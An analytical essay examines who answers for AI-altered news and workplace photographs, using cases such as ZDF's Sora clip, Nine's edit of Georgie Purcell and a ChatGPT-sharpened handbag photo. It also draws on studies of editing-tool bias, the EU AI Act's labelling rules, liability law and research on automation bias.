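The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), the main professional body for news photographers in the United States, sets out the individual photographer's duties in its code of ethics. Photographers must represent people accurately, give context, avoid stereotypes and treat their subjects with dignity. They must not intentionally alter the events they photograph. When they edit, they must preserve the picture's content and context and not manipulate it in ways that can mislead viewers or misrepresent the subject. If the right course isn't clear, they should consult colleagues with the highest standards.

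The rule about altering events contains the word "intentionally", but the rule about editing does not. An operator who let Photoshop invent Georgie Purcell's bare midriff would have breached the editing rule even without meaning to change her clothes, because the result misrepresented her. AP's standard is stricter. It forbids staff to add or remove any element, whether or not anyone is misled, as Colford explained in *AP reacts to alteration of photo* when the agency dropped Contreras.

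The NPPA opens its code by holding "those who manage visual news productions" accountable alongside visual journalists. Someone who approves an altered picture therefore has a duty under the same code as the photographer, though employers have rarely acted on that duty.

Like most such codes, this one is a promise by people who regard themselves as members of a profession. McCurry tried to exempt himself from it by calling his work "visual storytelling", but Sean D. Elliot, who chaired the NPPA's ethics committee, still judged him by a journalist's standards. DW reported the criticism under the heading "Ethical lapse". People who never claimed to be journalists are harder to hold to such a code. The NPPA can't discipline a press office, but it can criticise one, and in January 2026 it warned against government photo manipulation after the White House posted a doctored image of a protester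 arrested in Minneapolis (Schonauer, 2026, *NPPA Warns Against Government Photo Manipulation*).

### The ZDF correspondent

On 15 February 2026, *heute journal*, the main evening news programme of the German public broadcaster ZDF, showed a report on immigration raids in the United States. One scene appeared to show agents separating a mother from her children. The clip had been generated with OpenAI's Sora, with Sora's watermark visible on screen. Another clip, of a police officer leading away a minor, was real but came from a 2022 Florida case unrelated to immigration.

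ZDF first said the label identifying the clip as AI-generated had been lost through a "technical error" in transferring the report. But as Briegleb pointed out in *The AI images in the "heute journal" are a serious breach*, a label would not have made the clip acceptable, because ZDF's internal rules exclude AI-generated images of people and events from the news. On Tuesday the head of news apologised on air.

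On Friday the broadcaster recalled Nicola Albrecht, its New York correspondent, with immediate effect. She lost that post, but a recall does not in itself end someone's employment. Some English-language accounts nevertheless report a dismissal. Lunga's *Safeguarding journalistic integrity in age of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) says ZDF dismissed Albrecht, and Brussels Signal's *German state broadcaster recalls US correspondent over AI clip of ICE arrest* (2026) uses "recalls" in its headline but "dismissed" in its translation of ZDF's statement. AFP's *German broadcaster recalls correspondent over AI-generated images* (2026) and heise online's *ZDF recalls correspondent after AI fiasco* both report a recall.

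ZDF said that the *heute journal* editors should have noticed the AI footage when they approved the report. It did not say who had approved the report, and it announced no penalty for any editor. It said it would give staff more training and review its procedures. It cleared the presenter, Dunja Hayali, saying she had known nothing of the errors. Norbert Himmler, ZDF's director, faced strong criticism but won a new term until 2032 with 48 of 53 votes, according to osna.fm's *Himmler Re‑elected as ZDF Director Amid AI‑Video Scandal, Vows Comprehensive Verification Overhaul*.

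What Albrecht did is still in doubt. Two days earlier, another ZDF programme had broadcast a longer version of the report with authentic pictures and no AI. ZDF says Albrecht then adapted it for *heute journal* and added the two clips. Briegleb asked why a correspondent would deliver a sound report on Friday and falsify it by Sunday, and suspected that editors in Germany had made the change, which contradicts ZDF's account. Statement's *AI Scandal at ZDF Exposes German Public Media’s US Bias*, a hostile article based on leaked recordings, quotes the editor-in-chief, Bettina Schausten, telling staff that the clip had been "knowingly inserted" though without intent to deceive. Even if the quotation is accurate, it doesn't identify who inserted the clip. ZDF could have settled the matter by explaining who asked for a new version and who approved it.

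### The sharpened handbag

Olivia Reingold, a staff writer at the American news site The Free Press, attended the election night party of Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race in November 2026. She posted a photograph on X of a woman's shoes and handbag and listed the designer goods it showed. Readers noticed an unnaturally glossy sheen. According to Landymore (2026), in *Journalist Admits She Used AI to Edit Photo Smearing Democrat Voters*, image detectors found watermark data from an OpenAI model, and Vanity Fair observed that the Chanel bag didn't match the brand's designs and that the straps of the Valentino shoes had several holes the real ones lack.

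Reingold replied that she had used ChatGPT "to brighten and sharpen" the picture. She wrote that the woman was real and wore those items, and concluded, "The observation holds." The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT* quotes the post in full. No editor seems to have approved the picture before Reingold posted it. Neither article, both from 5 November, reports any action by The Free Press.

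The photograph was there to prove Reingold's observation about the brands, which may well be right. Reingold had asked only for a brighter, sharper picture, but the software also remade the details by which a reader could recognise a Chanel bag. The reply was more candid than an automation excuse, since it began with the writer's name and the words "I used ChatGPT". But it met only part of the duty to answer, because it explained the edit and still defended the result.

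### Why it should be a person

An image model has no intentions, and blame can't make it more careful. Photoshop would fill the same empty canvas much the same way before and after a scandal. McGuire, by contrast, said after the Walski affair that he was "going to be more cautious". An organisation can also learn, but only if its staff remember what went wrong and act differently.

An operator can also refuse an edit by rejecting every option the software offers, using a narrower picture or telling the producer that the graphic won't be ready. The Courant employee who found Walski's duplicated civilians had no special authority, but noticed them and told the copy desk. An organisation can't be relied on to keep its promise to check its pictures unless someone has the duty to look at them.

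It also helps to know in advance whose duty it is to answer for the edit. An approver whose name is on the picture has a reason to check it closely, because they will have to explain it later. When four people handle a graphic and none of them has that duty, each can assume that another has compared it with the original. This argument doesn't rely on the approver's good character, because having to explain the picture is reason enough to check it.

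Lunga, who teaches journalism in Qatar, objects to reporters "hiding behind the language of 'AI said so'" when their work turns out false. The same criticism fits Nine's apology, which attributed the change in the Purcell picture to Photoshop's automation. The apology would have been far more useful if it had said that somebody ran the tool, what they saw and why they kept the result. Only the person who ran the tool can explain what they saw and why they kept it.

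However, the precedents show how punishment can discourage disclosure. AP's editors had missed Contreras's alteration and learned of it only because he told them. He then lost his work with AP and his place in its archive. AP had a strong interest in showing that it tolerated no alterations, but the next photographer who alters a picture has good reason to keep quiet. If the aim is to find and correct false pictures, the penalty should probably be lighter for a disclosed error than for a concealed one.

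### Blaming the nearest person

Walski and Contreras knew exactly what they had added to their pictures or removed. An operator using generative expand may know only that the picture needs to be taller, so it is much less obvious that the operator deserves the traditional penalty.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator, by absorbing the blame, protects the reputation of the technology.

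Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured airspeed. The autopilot switched off and handed control to the pilots, who didn't understand what was happening. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes. But automation had left pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control when the situation was most confusing. Accounts that stop at pilot error leave out the designers and airlines who arranged the work that way.

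Newsrooms can arrange work similarly. A desk can use software to save the time a worker would have spent finding a fuller photograph, then rely on that worker to catch the software's mistakes. Photoshop produces the midriff, but the operator looks like its author because the operator clicked on it. The comparison with the pilots is limited, because they had about four minutes in a falling aircraft, while an operator can pause over a still picture and discard it at no risk to anyone. How far the operator is in a crumple zone depends on whether that chance to stop was real, given the operator's time and training and whether there was another photograph to compare.

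In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias reached the more radical conclusion that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. In his view, people can be responsible for a machine only if they can predict its behaviour and control it. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies what it does, so an operator who follows the instructions knows what to expect. A learning machine develops its behaviour from examples and experience, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict it. When it causes harm that nobody could foresee, nobody had the control that fair blame requires. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

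Nobody at Adobe wrote a rule giving politicians bare midriffs, and an operator who leaves the prompt box empty hasn't asked for one. Matthias's argument fits this far, but it works best for machines that act directly on the world, where people see the result only afterward. Photoshop shows its results so that a person can choose among them. The operator couldn't have predicted the midriff but could see it before choosing. Unpredictable software therefore leaves a gap in responsibility only when a competent person would have missed the change even after looking carefully. That may be true of the extra holes in a shoe strap, but not of a politician's missing dress.

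In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to holding people accountable for what computers do. One was the habit of blaming the computer, as a bank clerk might for an error or a travel agent for a lost booking. The excuse is persuasive because the computer often did help to cause the error. But once people have that explanation, Nissenbaum argued, they tend to stop looking for the human decisions behind it. ZDF's "technical error" was an excuse of this kind, because it directed attention to a missing label and away from the decision to use the clip.

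Another of Nissenbaum's barriers, the problem of many hands, explains why naming one person can also mislead. Many people contribute to a system, and perhaps none of them caused the harm alone or could have foreseen it. The person who cropped the photo, the operator, the approver and the manager who set up the desk all have a part in a finished graphic. If Nine had dismissed its operator, public interest in the other three would have ended, which is also what blaming "automation by Photoshop" was meant to achieve. Nissenbaum's argument is a good reason to look past the software for more than one person.

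### Accepting the duty in advance

One reply to the responsibility gap is that people can volunteer to take responsibility. In a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior officer could accept responsibility beforehand for whatever the weapons did, even for acts the officer couldn't control. Under their proposal, an army would deploy a weapon only if somebody was willing to take the blame for it.

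Accepting punishment for something one couldn't prevent is a lot to ask, and it might mean punishing an officer who had done everything right. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener rejects that version of responsibility in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022) and defends a milder one. He argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system causes, either before or after it happens. This gives them a duty to respond to those affected, but doesn't mean they accept that they deserve to suffer for the harm.

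This suits picture desks because an approver can sign off a graphic and promise that, if it turns out to be false, they will find out how it happened, tell the person pictured and see that the correction goes out. Approvers don't need to understand the image model to keep that promise, or to claim that they would have spotted every false pixel. They do need the authority to delay a graphic or order a correction, because without it they could do no more than apologise for an error.

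The person must also accept the duty voluntarily. An editor who takes a job approving pictures, with the authority and pay that go with it, has meaningfully accepted that duty. When a manager makes a junior employee sign for pictures that nobody has time to check, the signature only formalizes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for failures they had little control over.

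Another reply is that using the software is a choice, and nobody has to let a model generate the lower half of a politician's body. An operator who knows that generative expand makes things up, and uses it on a news picture anyway, has taken a risk with someone else's appearance. The operator can't then use surprise at the result as an excuse, because an unexpected result was the risk they took. We judge a driver who knowingly sets off with faulty brakes by the decision to drive, even though the driver has no control once the brakes fail.

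The reply is strong when the person knew about the risk and had an alternative. It applies quite well to Reingold, since nobody is reported to have made Reingold put the photograph through ChatGPT, and the original would have served as evidence. It is weaker for journalists who have to use the software at work, because somebody else has made the choice. The Society of Professional Journalists acknowledged this situation when it decided against a ban.

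### A deadline and no training

Suppose a graphics worker has twenty minutes to make a tall picture of a politician, but the only copy on the server stops at the chest. A month ago, a manager enabled generative tools and told everyone to use them to work faster, but gave no training and set no rule about pictures of real people. The worker uses the tools to extend the picture downwards and chooses the option with the cleanest join. A producer glances at the result, in which the politician's clothes are wrong, and broadcasts it.

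Defenders of personal responsibility can point to several failures here. The worker saw a body that had not been in the photograph and didn't ask where it came from. A quick search would probably have found a photograph that showed more. Even without training, most people would realise that a program can't know what was outside the frame, though some might assume it had recovered a hidden part of the original file. The producer had less to do with the tool, but approving the graphic was the producer's job.

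Elish's argument applies just as clearly. The manager decided how fast the work had to go and which functions were available, and gave nobody a reason to distrust the result. Dismissing the worker would leave those conditions in place for the next shift. The worker also hadn't agreed in advance to answer for the tool, since refusing to use it wasn't a realistic option.

I think it is fair to require all of them to answer for the edit and to scale the consequences to the choices each one had. The worker should explain which copy was used, what was in the prompt box and what the other options looked like, and should learn to check. The producer should explain the approval. The manager decided to use the software, so the argument that using it is a choice applies mainly to the manager, who should face the heavier consequences. Reuters came close to this in 2006, when it stopped working with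 Hajj, dismissed a superior and moved dust removal to people with better screens.

If the manager had trained the worker, banned generative expand on news photographs and allowed an hour for the job, the worker who used it anyway would bear most of the fault. If the worker had noticed the wrong clothes and kept them because they looked better, the case would be close to Walski's, and the software would hardly matter. If the worker had warned the producer and the producer had broadcast the graphic anyway, the producer would be the one to discipline.

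## The case that the toolmaker shares the answer

The worker, the producer and the manager in that example all relied on a program someone else had designed. None of them picked the images that trained the model or decided to let it run with an empty prompt box. If the program makes the same kind of error for many customers, holding only the newsroom responsible leaves out the company best placed to correct it. One bad picture might be bad luck, so this position depends on evidence that editing tools regularly add things nobody asked for.

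### Six politicians and an empty prompt box

Soon after Nine's apology, Cam Wilson of Crikey looked for a pattern. He installed a fresh copy of Photoshop on a new Adobe account and collected photographs of three women politicians, Purcell, Jacinta Allan and Pauline Hanson, and three men, Anthony Albanese, Peter Dutton and Adam Bandt. The photographs were taken from similar angles and ended just below the chest. Some showed parliamentary clothes and others casual ones. He extended each picture downwards with generative fill, a tool closely related to generative expand, leaving the prompt box empty and looking only at the first three options.

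Photoshop put every woman in more revealing clothes in at least some of the results. Using what seemed to be the same crop Nine had used, it gave Purcell bikini briefs or tiny shorts. It gave Allan briefs, and Hanson a short dress in one picture and a bare midriff with sports tights in another. Only one photograph of a woman, Allan in a blouse, led to trousers. The men in suits always got the rest of a suit, and the men in T-shirts got jeans or other full-length trousers.

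Wilson called the experiment "far from scientific" because he had made few attempts with few people, and the photographs still varied a lot. He also pointed out that a man's suit jacket nearly always comes with matching trousers, while a woman's blouse can go with almost anything, so the model could more easily get the women's clothes wrong. That might explain why it generated a skirt in place of a dress, but it doesn't explain well why it generated briefs on a state premier.

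If sex made no difference, and three of the six people were going to get revealing clothes anyway, the chance that all three would be women is 1 in 20. That is suggestive, but the calculation assumes that the six sets of photographs were otherwise comparable, and they weren't.

A reader who seemed to know the software well suggested that Adobe's image model continues a woman's body the way an advertisement might because Adobe trains it on its own library of stock photographs, which photographers make for advertisers. Adobe could test that explanation with thousands of pictures, but outsiders can't inspect the training data. Wilson replied that many users don't know about such biases, and that hoping they will bear them in mind won't work.

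### A photograph in a newsletter

Rhiannon Morgan, a 30-year-old from Bridgend in Wales, has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic condition that makes the skin grow too quickly and blister. A workplace newsletter printed a photograph that showed her with smooth skin and without the redness and hard skin on her hands. Somebody had reportedly used AI to rearrange the pictures without intending to change anyone's appearance, according to Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026).

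The design company Canva said that it "does not automatically retouch photos" and was looking into what had happened. It has not confirmed a cause, so the photograph is only weak evidence that Canva's software alters faces without being asked. The case better illustrates who can find the cause. Morgan can say that the picture is wrong, and her employer can print a correction, but if the change happened inside Canva's software, probably only Canva can explain it.

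In October 2026, in a test separate from Morgan's case, BBC Wales gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences, such as scars and skin conditions, and the instruction "make this person normal". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences and left clothing and hair unchanged. Claude and Meta AI refused. With a second photograph, Gemini also refused, while ChatGPT and Grok again made the change.

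Someone requested these edits, so the test doesn't show that the tools erase scars unprompted. But given the same words and the same photograph, one company's product made the edit and another's refused. The companies had built different safeguards, and a user who types an ill-considered instruction gets whichever result the company has made likely.

### Counting changes nobody requested

In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo* (Marie Claire, July 2026), Smith describes asking an AI tool to add a dog to a photograph and getting back an altered version of her own face. Researchers have now counted such changes across far more pictures.

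Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) evaluated about a million images in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*. They gave six editing models photographs of celebrities and four typed instructions in a row, such as a new hair colour and then a hat, with each edit starting from the previous result. After every edit, another AI model recorded eight features, including hair colour, beard, glasses and head direction. If a request for red hair also produced stubble, they counted the stubble as an unrequested change.

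The models made an average of 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. Flux-Dev made 64 on one set of photographs and 68 on the other, while the other five models made between 14 and 28. Faces also changed, and for most models a face-recognition program's similarity score averaged 22 to 32 per cent below that of the original photograph over the four edits.

The recording model agreed with human annotators about 80 per cent of the time, so some of the changes it counted may be errors. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than the exact rate. The recording model also recorded nothing about clothes or body shape, which the edit got wrong in Purcell's picture.

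All the models made more unrequested changes to men than to women, especially to dark-skinned men, and usually more to old faces than to young ones. Two of the eight features were beards and moustaches, which gives the software more to change on a man's face and may explain why the result for men and women looks like the opposite of Crikey's. Facial hair explains less well why dark-skinned men fared worse than light-skinned men.

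Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked directly at skin colour in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*. They chose 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age groups. Three open-weight editors, which anyone can download and run, each applied 20 instructions to every portrait, producing 5,040 pictures. The instructions asked for a chief executive, a cleaner or a wheelchair user, for example, and none mentioned race, skin colour or gender. Two AI models then compared each result with its original.

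Depending on the editor, 62 to 71 per cent of the results had lighter skin than the original. The figure was 72 to 75 per cent for Indian and Black portraits, 54 per cent for East Asian ones and 44 per cent for White ones. Thirty people who rated a sample also found that the change in skin tone differed by race. But on the 500 unmodified edits that both people and AI models scored, the average shift towards lighter skin was about a third as large in the people's scores as in the models'. The bias is probably real, but the percentages depend on AI models that seem to exaggerate it.

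Both studies mostly used models from 2025. Ilyosbekov (2026), in *Localize, Don't Beautify*, tested newer commercial ones in November 2026: OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 in two versions, Google's Nano Banana 2.1, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro and FLUX 3 from Black Forest Labs. The tools had to preview cosmetic surgery on computer-generated faces, either tightening the jaw and neck or reshaping the nose. Every request included instructions not to smooth skin, remove wrinkles or change the person's identity.

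The tools often changed areas outside the request. Ilyosbekov measured the average colour change in the requested area and in a protected zone of the upper face. With instructions alone, the median change was 6.6 in the requested area and 3.14 in the protected zone. One jawline edit smoothed the forehead and the skin around the eyes.

Ilyosbekov then pasted only the requested area of the tool's output onto the original photograph. The median change in the protected zone fell to 0.04, while the requested area kept most of its edit, at 6.1. The small change in the protected zone is almost guaranteed, because the method keeps the original pixels there. But the result shows that the repair is simple and works with every tool in the test.

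This small pilot scored 151 edits, each tool produced one picture per condition, and no surgeon judged the results. A good score can also mislead. In the jaw and neck task, FLUX 3 left the protected zone almost untouched, but only because it barely made the edit and returned near-copies of the original.

These three studies support the claim that current tools change things nobody mentioned, sometimes against explicit instructions. None measured how often a working newsroom or office would get a harmful result, and none tested Photoshop's generative expand.

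### What the toolmaker can do and its customers can't

A newsroom sees only its own errors. If Photoshop gives one politician a bare midriff, the graphics desk may reasonably think it got a bad result and generate three more. Adobe can run the same edit on ten thousand portraits and find out whether women get different clothes from men. An individual worker has neither the time nor the reason to do that, and can't spot a pattern like the one Seo and colleagues found by looking at a single portrait, because slightly lighter skin looks like a slightly brighter photograph.

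The toolmaker also sets the defaults. It decides whether users can leave the prompt box empty, how many options to offer, how strongly the model edits, and whether to warn users when the empty area would cut through a person's body. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) compared settings for three methods of editing photographs of the retina. Choosing the settings only for realism and a successful edit made two of the methods lose more of the features that identify a particular eye than necessary. Settings that also took identity into account made the edits slightly gentler, with very little loss of realism. With one method's original settings, human readers judged that the edited picture showed a different eye more often than they judged that it showed the same one.

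An engineer, not the user, makes that choice once, and it then affects every picture. Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic study of law, argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. For a defect that repeats across millions of edits and that few users would notice, that is the toolmaker. Seo and colleagues found a simple remedy, which was to put a description of the person's skin, hair and facial features before each instruction. On the editor that altered apparent race most, this cut the race-change score, on a scale from 1 to 5, by 1.48 points for Black portraits and by only 0.06 for White ones. Users could add such a description themselves, but only if they knew about the problem.

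The argument is weaker for models that anyone can download. A company that publishes a model can test it before release but can't monitor how people use it or remove a faulty version from their computers. The argument is also weaker for the Purcell picture than it first appears. Crikey's test concerned a bias in what Photoshop generates, and Adobe could reduce that bias. But even an improved program would have no information about what Purcell was wearing below the edge of the photograph. A modest skirt would have been less insulting but still false. Adobe can fairly be held responsible for a pattern of revealing clothes, but Nine was responsible for the decision to put generated clothes into a news graphic.

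Toolmakers could also cite Ilyosbekov's repair in their own defence. If a customer can protect the rest of a face with a simple mask, a careful hospital or newsroom has no excuse for leaving it out. That argument is reasonable for an organisation with software developers, but for everyone else it makes more sense for the toolmaker to build the mask into the product. Photoshop's generative expand largely works this way already, whereas the tools that Ilyosbekov tested can redraw the whole picture, which leaves the user much more to check.

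### How far Adobe's reply reaches

In its reply to Nine, Adobe said that such a change needs a person's intervention and approval. That approval was the last point at which somebody could have stopped the picture, and a bare midriff is easy to spot.

If all three options Photoshop offers show a woman in briefs, the operator can reject them, but the company still produced them from a photograph of a politician at work. A car maker couldn't answer a complaint about brakes that pull to the left by pointing out that the driver was steering. The driver has a duty to watch the road and the maker has a duty to fix the brakes, and neither duty reduces the other.

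Approval is also less precise than Adobe's wording suggests, because the operator approves the whole picture, including every change in it. When a user asks one of Nair and colleagues' models for a new hairstyle and it also changes the hair colour, a single click accepts both. The click is evidence that the user wanted the result, and perhaps that they looked at it, but not that they noticed the change in colour. Adobe's argument is therefore stronger for large, visible changes than for small ones, which the company is better placed than the user to discover.

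Nine and Adobe had different duties. Only Nine could correct its own broadcast, while Adobe could have tested whether the function treats women differently, explained the result and changed the model or its warnings. A fair objection is that an organisation will use shared responsibility as an excuse, and Nine had already tried something close to that. But a newsroom that reports the fault to its supplier still has to correct its own picture.

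### How EU law divides the duties

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, makes part of this division law. A toolmaker must put a machine-readable mark on pictures its system generates or manipulates, and make sure people can detect them as AI output. A deployer that uses AI to make a deepfake must tell viewers that it did.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an organisation can be the deployer of an AI system without having technical control over it. Employees who work under its instructions, such as journalists and web designers, are not separate deployers, and neither are freelancers whom it directs. Under Article 50, then, a European company in Nine's position would be responsible for the label, rather than its graphics worker. The worker can still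 be held to account under employment rules and professional codes.

An organisation that only passes on AI content made by others, without authority over the system that made it, isn't a deployer either. Der Spiegel therefore probably wouldn't have had to label the SalamPix pictures. That duty would have fallen on whoever generated them professionally, if that person foresaw their use in the EU. The Commission encourages organisations that pass on such content to keep any marks in place.

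The deployer can't rely on the toolmaker's mark, such as a hidden watermark, because viewers must be able to see the label without special software. The mark also doesn't identify who made the edit. The Commission says that marking concerns how the content came about, and that toolmakers should not process information about its creator for this purpose. Toolmakers don't have to keep a full editing history either. Voluntary systems such as content credentials serve that purpose. Marking and labelling under Article 50 can therefore show the public that AI altered a picture, but not who at the network allowed its use.

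### Why an editor's approval doesn't remove the label

Article 50's exception for human review applies only to text, not to pictures. Under the second subparagraph of Article 50(4), a publisher need not label AI-generated text on matters of public interest if somebody has reviewed it or exercised editorial control, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The first subparagraph, on deepfakes, contains no such exception. It exempts uses that the law authorises for fighting crime, and it allows a less intrusive label for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works.

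Under the European Commission's standard, AI text is exempt from labelling only if a reviewer has examined its substance and at least checked the facts. If AI changes the text after an editor has signed it off, the exemption no longer applies. A deepfake image has to be labelled even if an editor has studied it, checked it with the person in it and approved it.

That makes sense for pictures. An editor can check that the statements in a text are true, whoever wrote them, but approving a generated photograph doesn't make it the camera record it appears to be. The rule also limits what Adobe's reply can achieve in Europe, since human approval of a false picture doesn't remove the duty to disclose how it was made.

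### When a taller picture counts as ordinary editing

Toolmakers don't have to mark the results of standard editing, or of edits that don't substantially alter the material or its meaning. The Commission's examples include minor cropping, colour correction, noise removal and sharpening for clarity. They also include "pixel filling for aspect ratio adaptation", which fairly describes what Nine said it was doing.

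The Commission's examples of edits that need a mark include altering a person's body shape or skin colour, substantially changing a face, and inserting or removing objects in a way that changes the meaning. So the same function, started in the same way, can produce an edit that needs a mark or one that doesn't, depending on what the model puts in the empty area. The toolmaker can't know in advance which it will produce, so the safest course for Adobe is to mark every generated extension.

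For deployers, the question is whether the result is a deepfake, meaning AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer did not intend to deceive anyone. Extending the background of an advertisement will usually have little effect on what viewers believe, but the Commission treats journalistic images more strictly, warning that substantial AI editing, even of background details, may go beyond standard editorial practice.

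The table applies these rules to cases like those already described, as if they happened in the EU today. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

| Case | Must the toolmaker mark the picture? | Must the organisation using the tool label it? |
|---|---|---|
| Photoshop makes a politician's photo taller and continues the dress correctly | Probably not | Open to argument, because part of a news photo is generated |
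| Photoshop makes the photo taller and adds a bare midriff | Yes | Almost certainly |
| ChatGPT sharpens a photo and redraws the details of a handbag | Probably, because the edit changed more than clarity | Probably, if the details affect what readers believe |
| A news programme shows a generated clip of an arrest | Yes | Yes |
| A newspaper unknowingly buys and prints an AI fake | Yes | Probably not, because the newspaper had no authority over the tool |

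In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, written before the guidelines were final, Garina (2026) worried about the uncertainty in such borderline cases, noting that the distinction between a deepfake and ordinary editing depended on case-by-case judgements. The final guidelines give more examples but still rely on case-by-case judgements.

A label would have been a poor remedy for Purcell anyway. A caption reading "AI-manipulated" would have met the duty to disclose, but the graphic would still have shown her in clothes she never wore. The Commission says that a label doesn't make an unlawful picture lawful. Data protection law and people's rights over their own image apply separately.

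### The code of practice, the delay and the fines

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* fills in the practical details. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. It has one section for toolmakers and another for deployers, and companies can sign either. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) reported on 30 July that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had confirmed that the code is adequate. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to show that their own methods are good enough.

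Toolmakers who sign the code commit to using at least two layers of marking where necessary, such as metadata and a watermark, because no single technique meets all the Act's requirements, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026). They also provide a way for others to detect the marks. Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that the code encourages them to add a button that lets users put a visible label on a picture. Deployers commit to placing visible labels where people will notice them and to having internal processes to support them. Garina also lists staff training and a way to deal with missing or incorrect labels.

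The code and Article 50 concern disclosure, so they don't require a toolmaker to find out whether its model undresses women or lightens skin. A company could comply by correctly marking every picture, including the biased ones.

Makers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 did not have to mark pictures until 2 December. Deployers got no such delay, so for four months a newsroom could have had to label a deepfake from a tool whose maker didn't yet have to mark it. Pictures from before 2 August don't need to be labelled retroactively.

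A breach can cost a toolmaker or deployer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone affected can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act, but a fine doesn't compensate the person in the picture.

### Defamation and defective products

Compensation would have to come from other law. In both Australia and England, a defamation claim starts with whoever published the false material, even if they meant no harm. Nine would have been the obvious defendant for the Purcell graphic, and showing that Photoshop had generated the midriff would not have been a defence.

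Serious harm to her reputation would have been harder to show. Purcell would have had to argue that viewers thought less of an MP for baring her midriff, which comes close to accepting the double standard she was objecting to. Nine's quick apology and the wide coverage of the error would also have limited the damage. But viewers who saw only the graphic had no way to know it was false, which would have helped her. In 1995 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected a claim by two actors from the Australian soap opera *Neighbours*. A newspaper had printed their faces on other people's near-naked bodies, but its article made clear that the pictures were fakes.

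A defamation claim against Adobe would have been much weaker, because Adobe showed the generated options to one person at Nine, who had the means to know that the software had made them up. The American radio host Mark Walters lost a comparable case against OpenAI in 2025, after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement in an answer to a journalist, who didn't believe it. The Georgia court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that its output could be wrong. Warnings can therefore protect a toolmaker in court as well as protecting its users, so companies have a reason to display them, though perhaps no reason to fix the fault.

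Product liability, the law on defective goods, looks more promising because it deals with the maker directly. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it only compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. Embarrassment or a damaged reputation isn't enough by itself. If software altered a scan and a doctor injured the patient as a result, the patient might have a claim against the software's maker. Someone in Purcell's position probably wouldn't, unless the picture had made her ill.

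### What the contract says about output

Between the toolmaker and its customer, the contract matters more than any of these laws. Standard software terms commonly provide the product "as is", make the customer responsible for how it uses the output and limit the damages it can claim. A newsroom that accepts such terms with a click has usually agreed to bear most of the cost of a false picture. The terms don't bind the person in the picture, who never agreed to them, and they can't remove the toolmaker's duties under the AI Act.

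Vendors sometimes accept responsibility for what their models generate. Since 2023 Adobe has offered some business customers protection against copyright claims over images made with Firefly. It could do so because it controlled the training data and judged the risk to be small. That protection wouldn't help a broadcaster whose graphic misrepresents someone, but it suggests that a toolmaker can answer for its model's output. A large broadcaster could bargain for a similar commitment covering edits it didn't request, or at least for test results and notice when the model changes. A small newspaper that pays by monthly subscription has little chance of negotiating any of these terms.

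## Whether a reviewer can see what the software changed

All three positions assume that somebody could have checked the image. One holds that the publisher should have arranged the check, another that the operator or approver should have carried it out, and Adobe's reply to Nine was that a person had the opportunity to do so. When Georgie Purcell posted the original photograph beside Nine's graphic, anyone could see that her dress had become a top and skirt. According to the network, its staff had started from a cropped copy, so the only picture they had of her whole outfit was the false one. Whether a reviewer catches an AI edit depends on whether they check the image and what they can compare it with.

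### Why people stop checking

Psychologists studied the first of these problems in cockpits, where software monitors the instruments and gives pilots instructions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated result and neglect signs that it is wrong. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the software didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction although better evidence contradicts it.

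Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They steered with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

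Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3 per cent), while students with the aid missed 2.44 (41 per cent). Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each error by glancing at the gauges or the map. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six, and only one student obeyed none.

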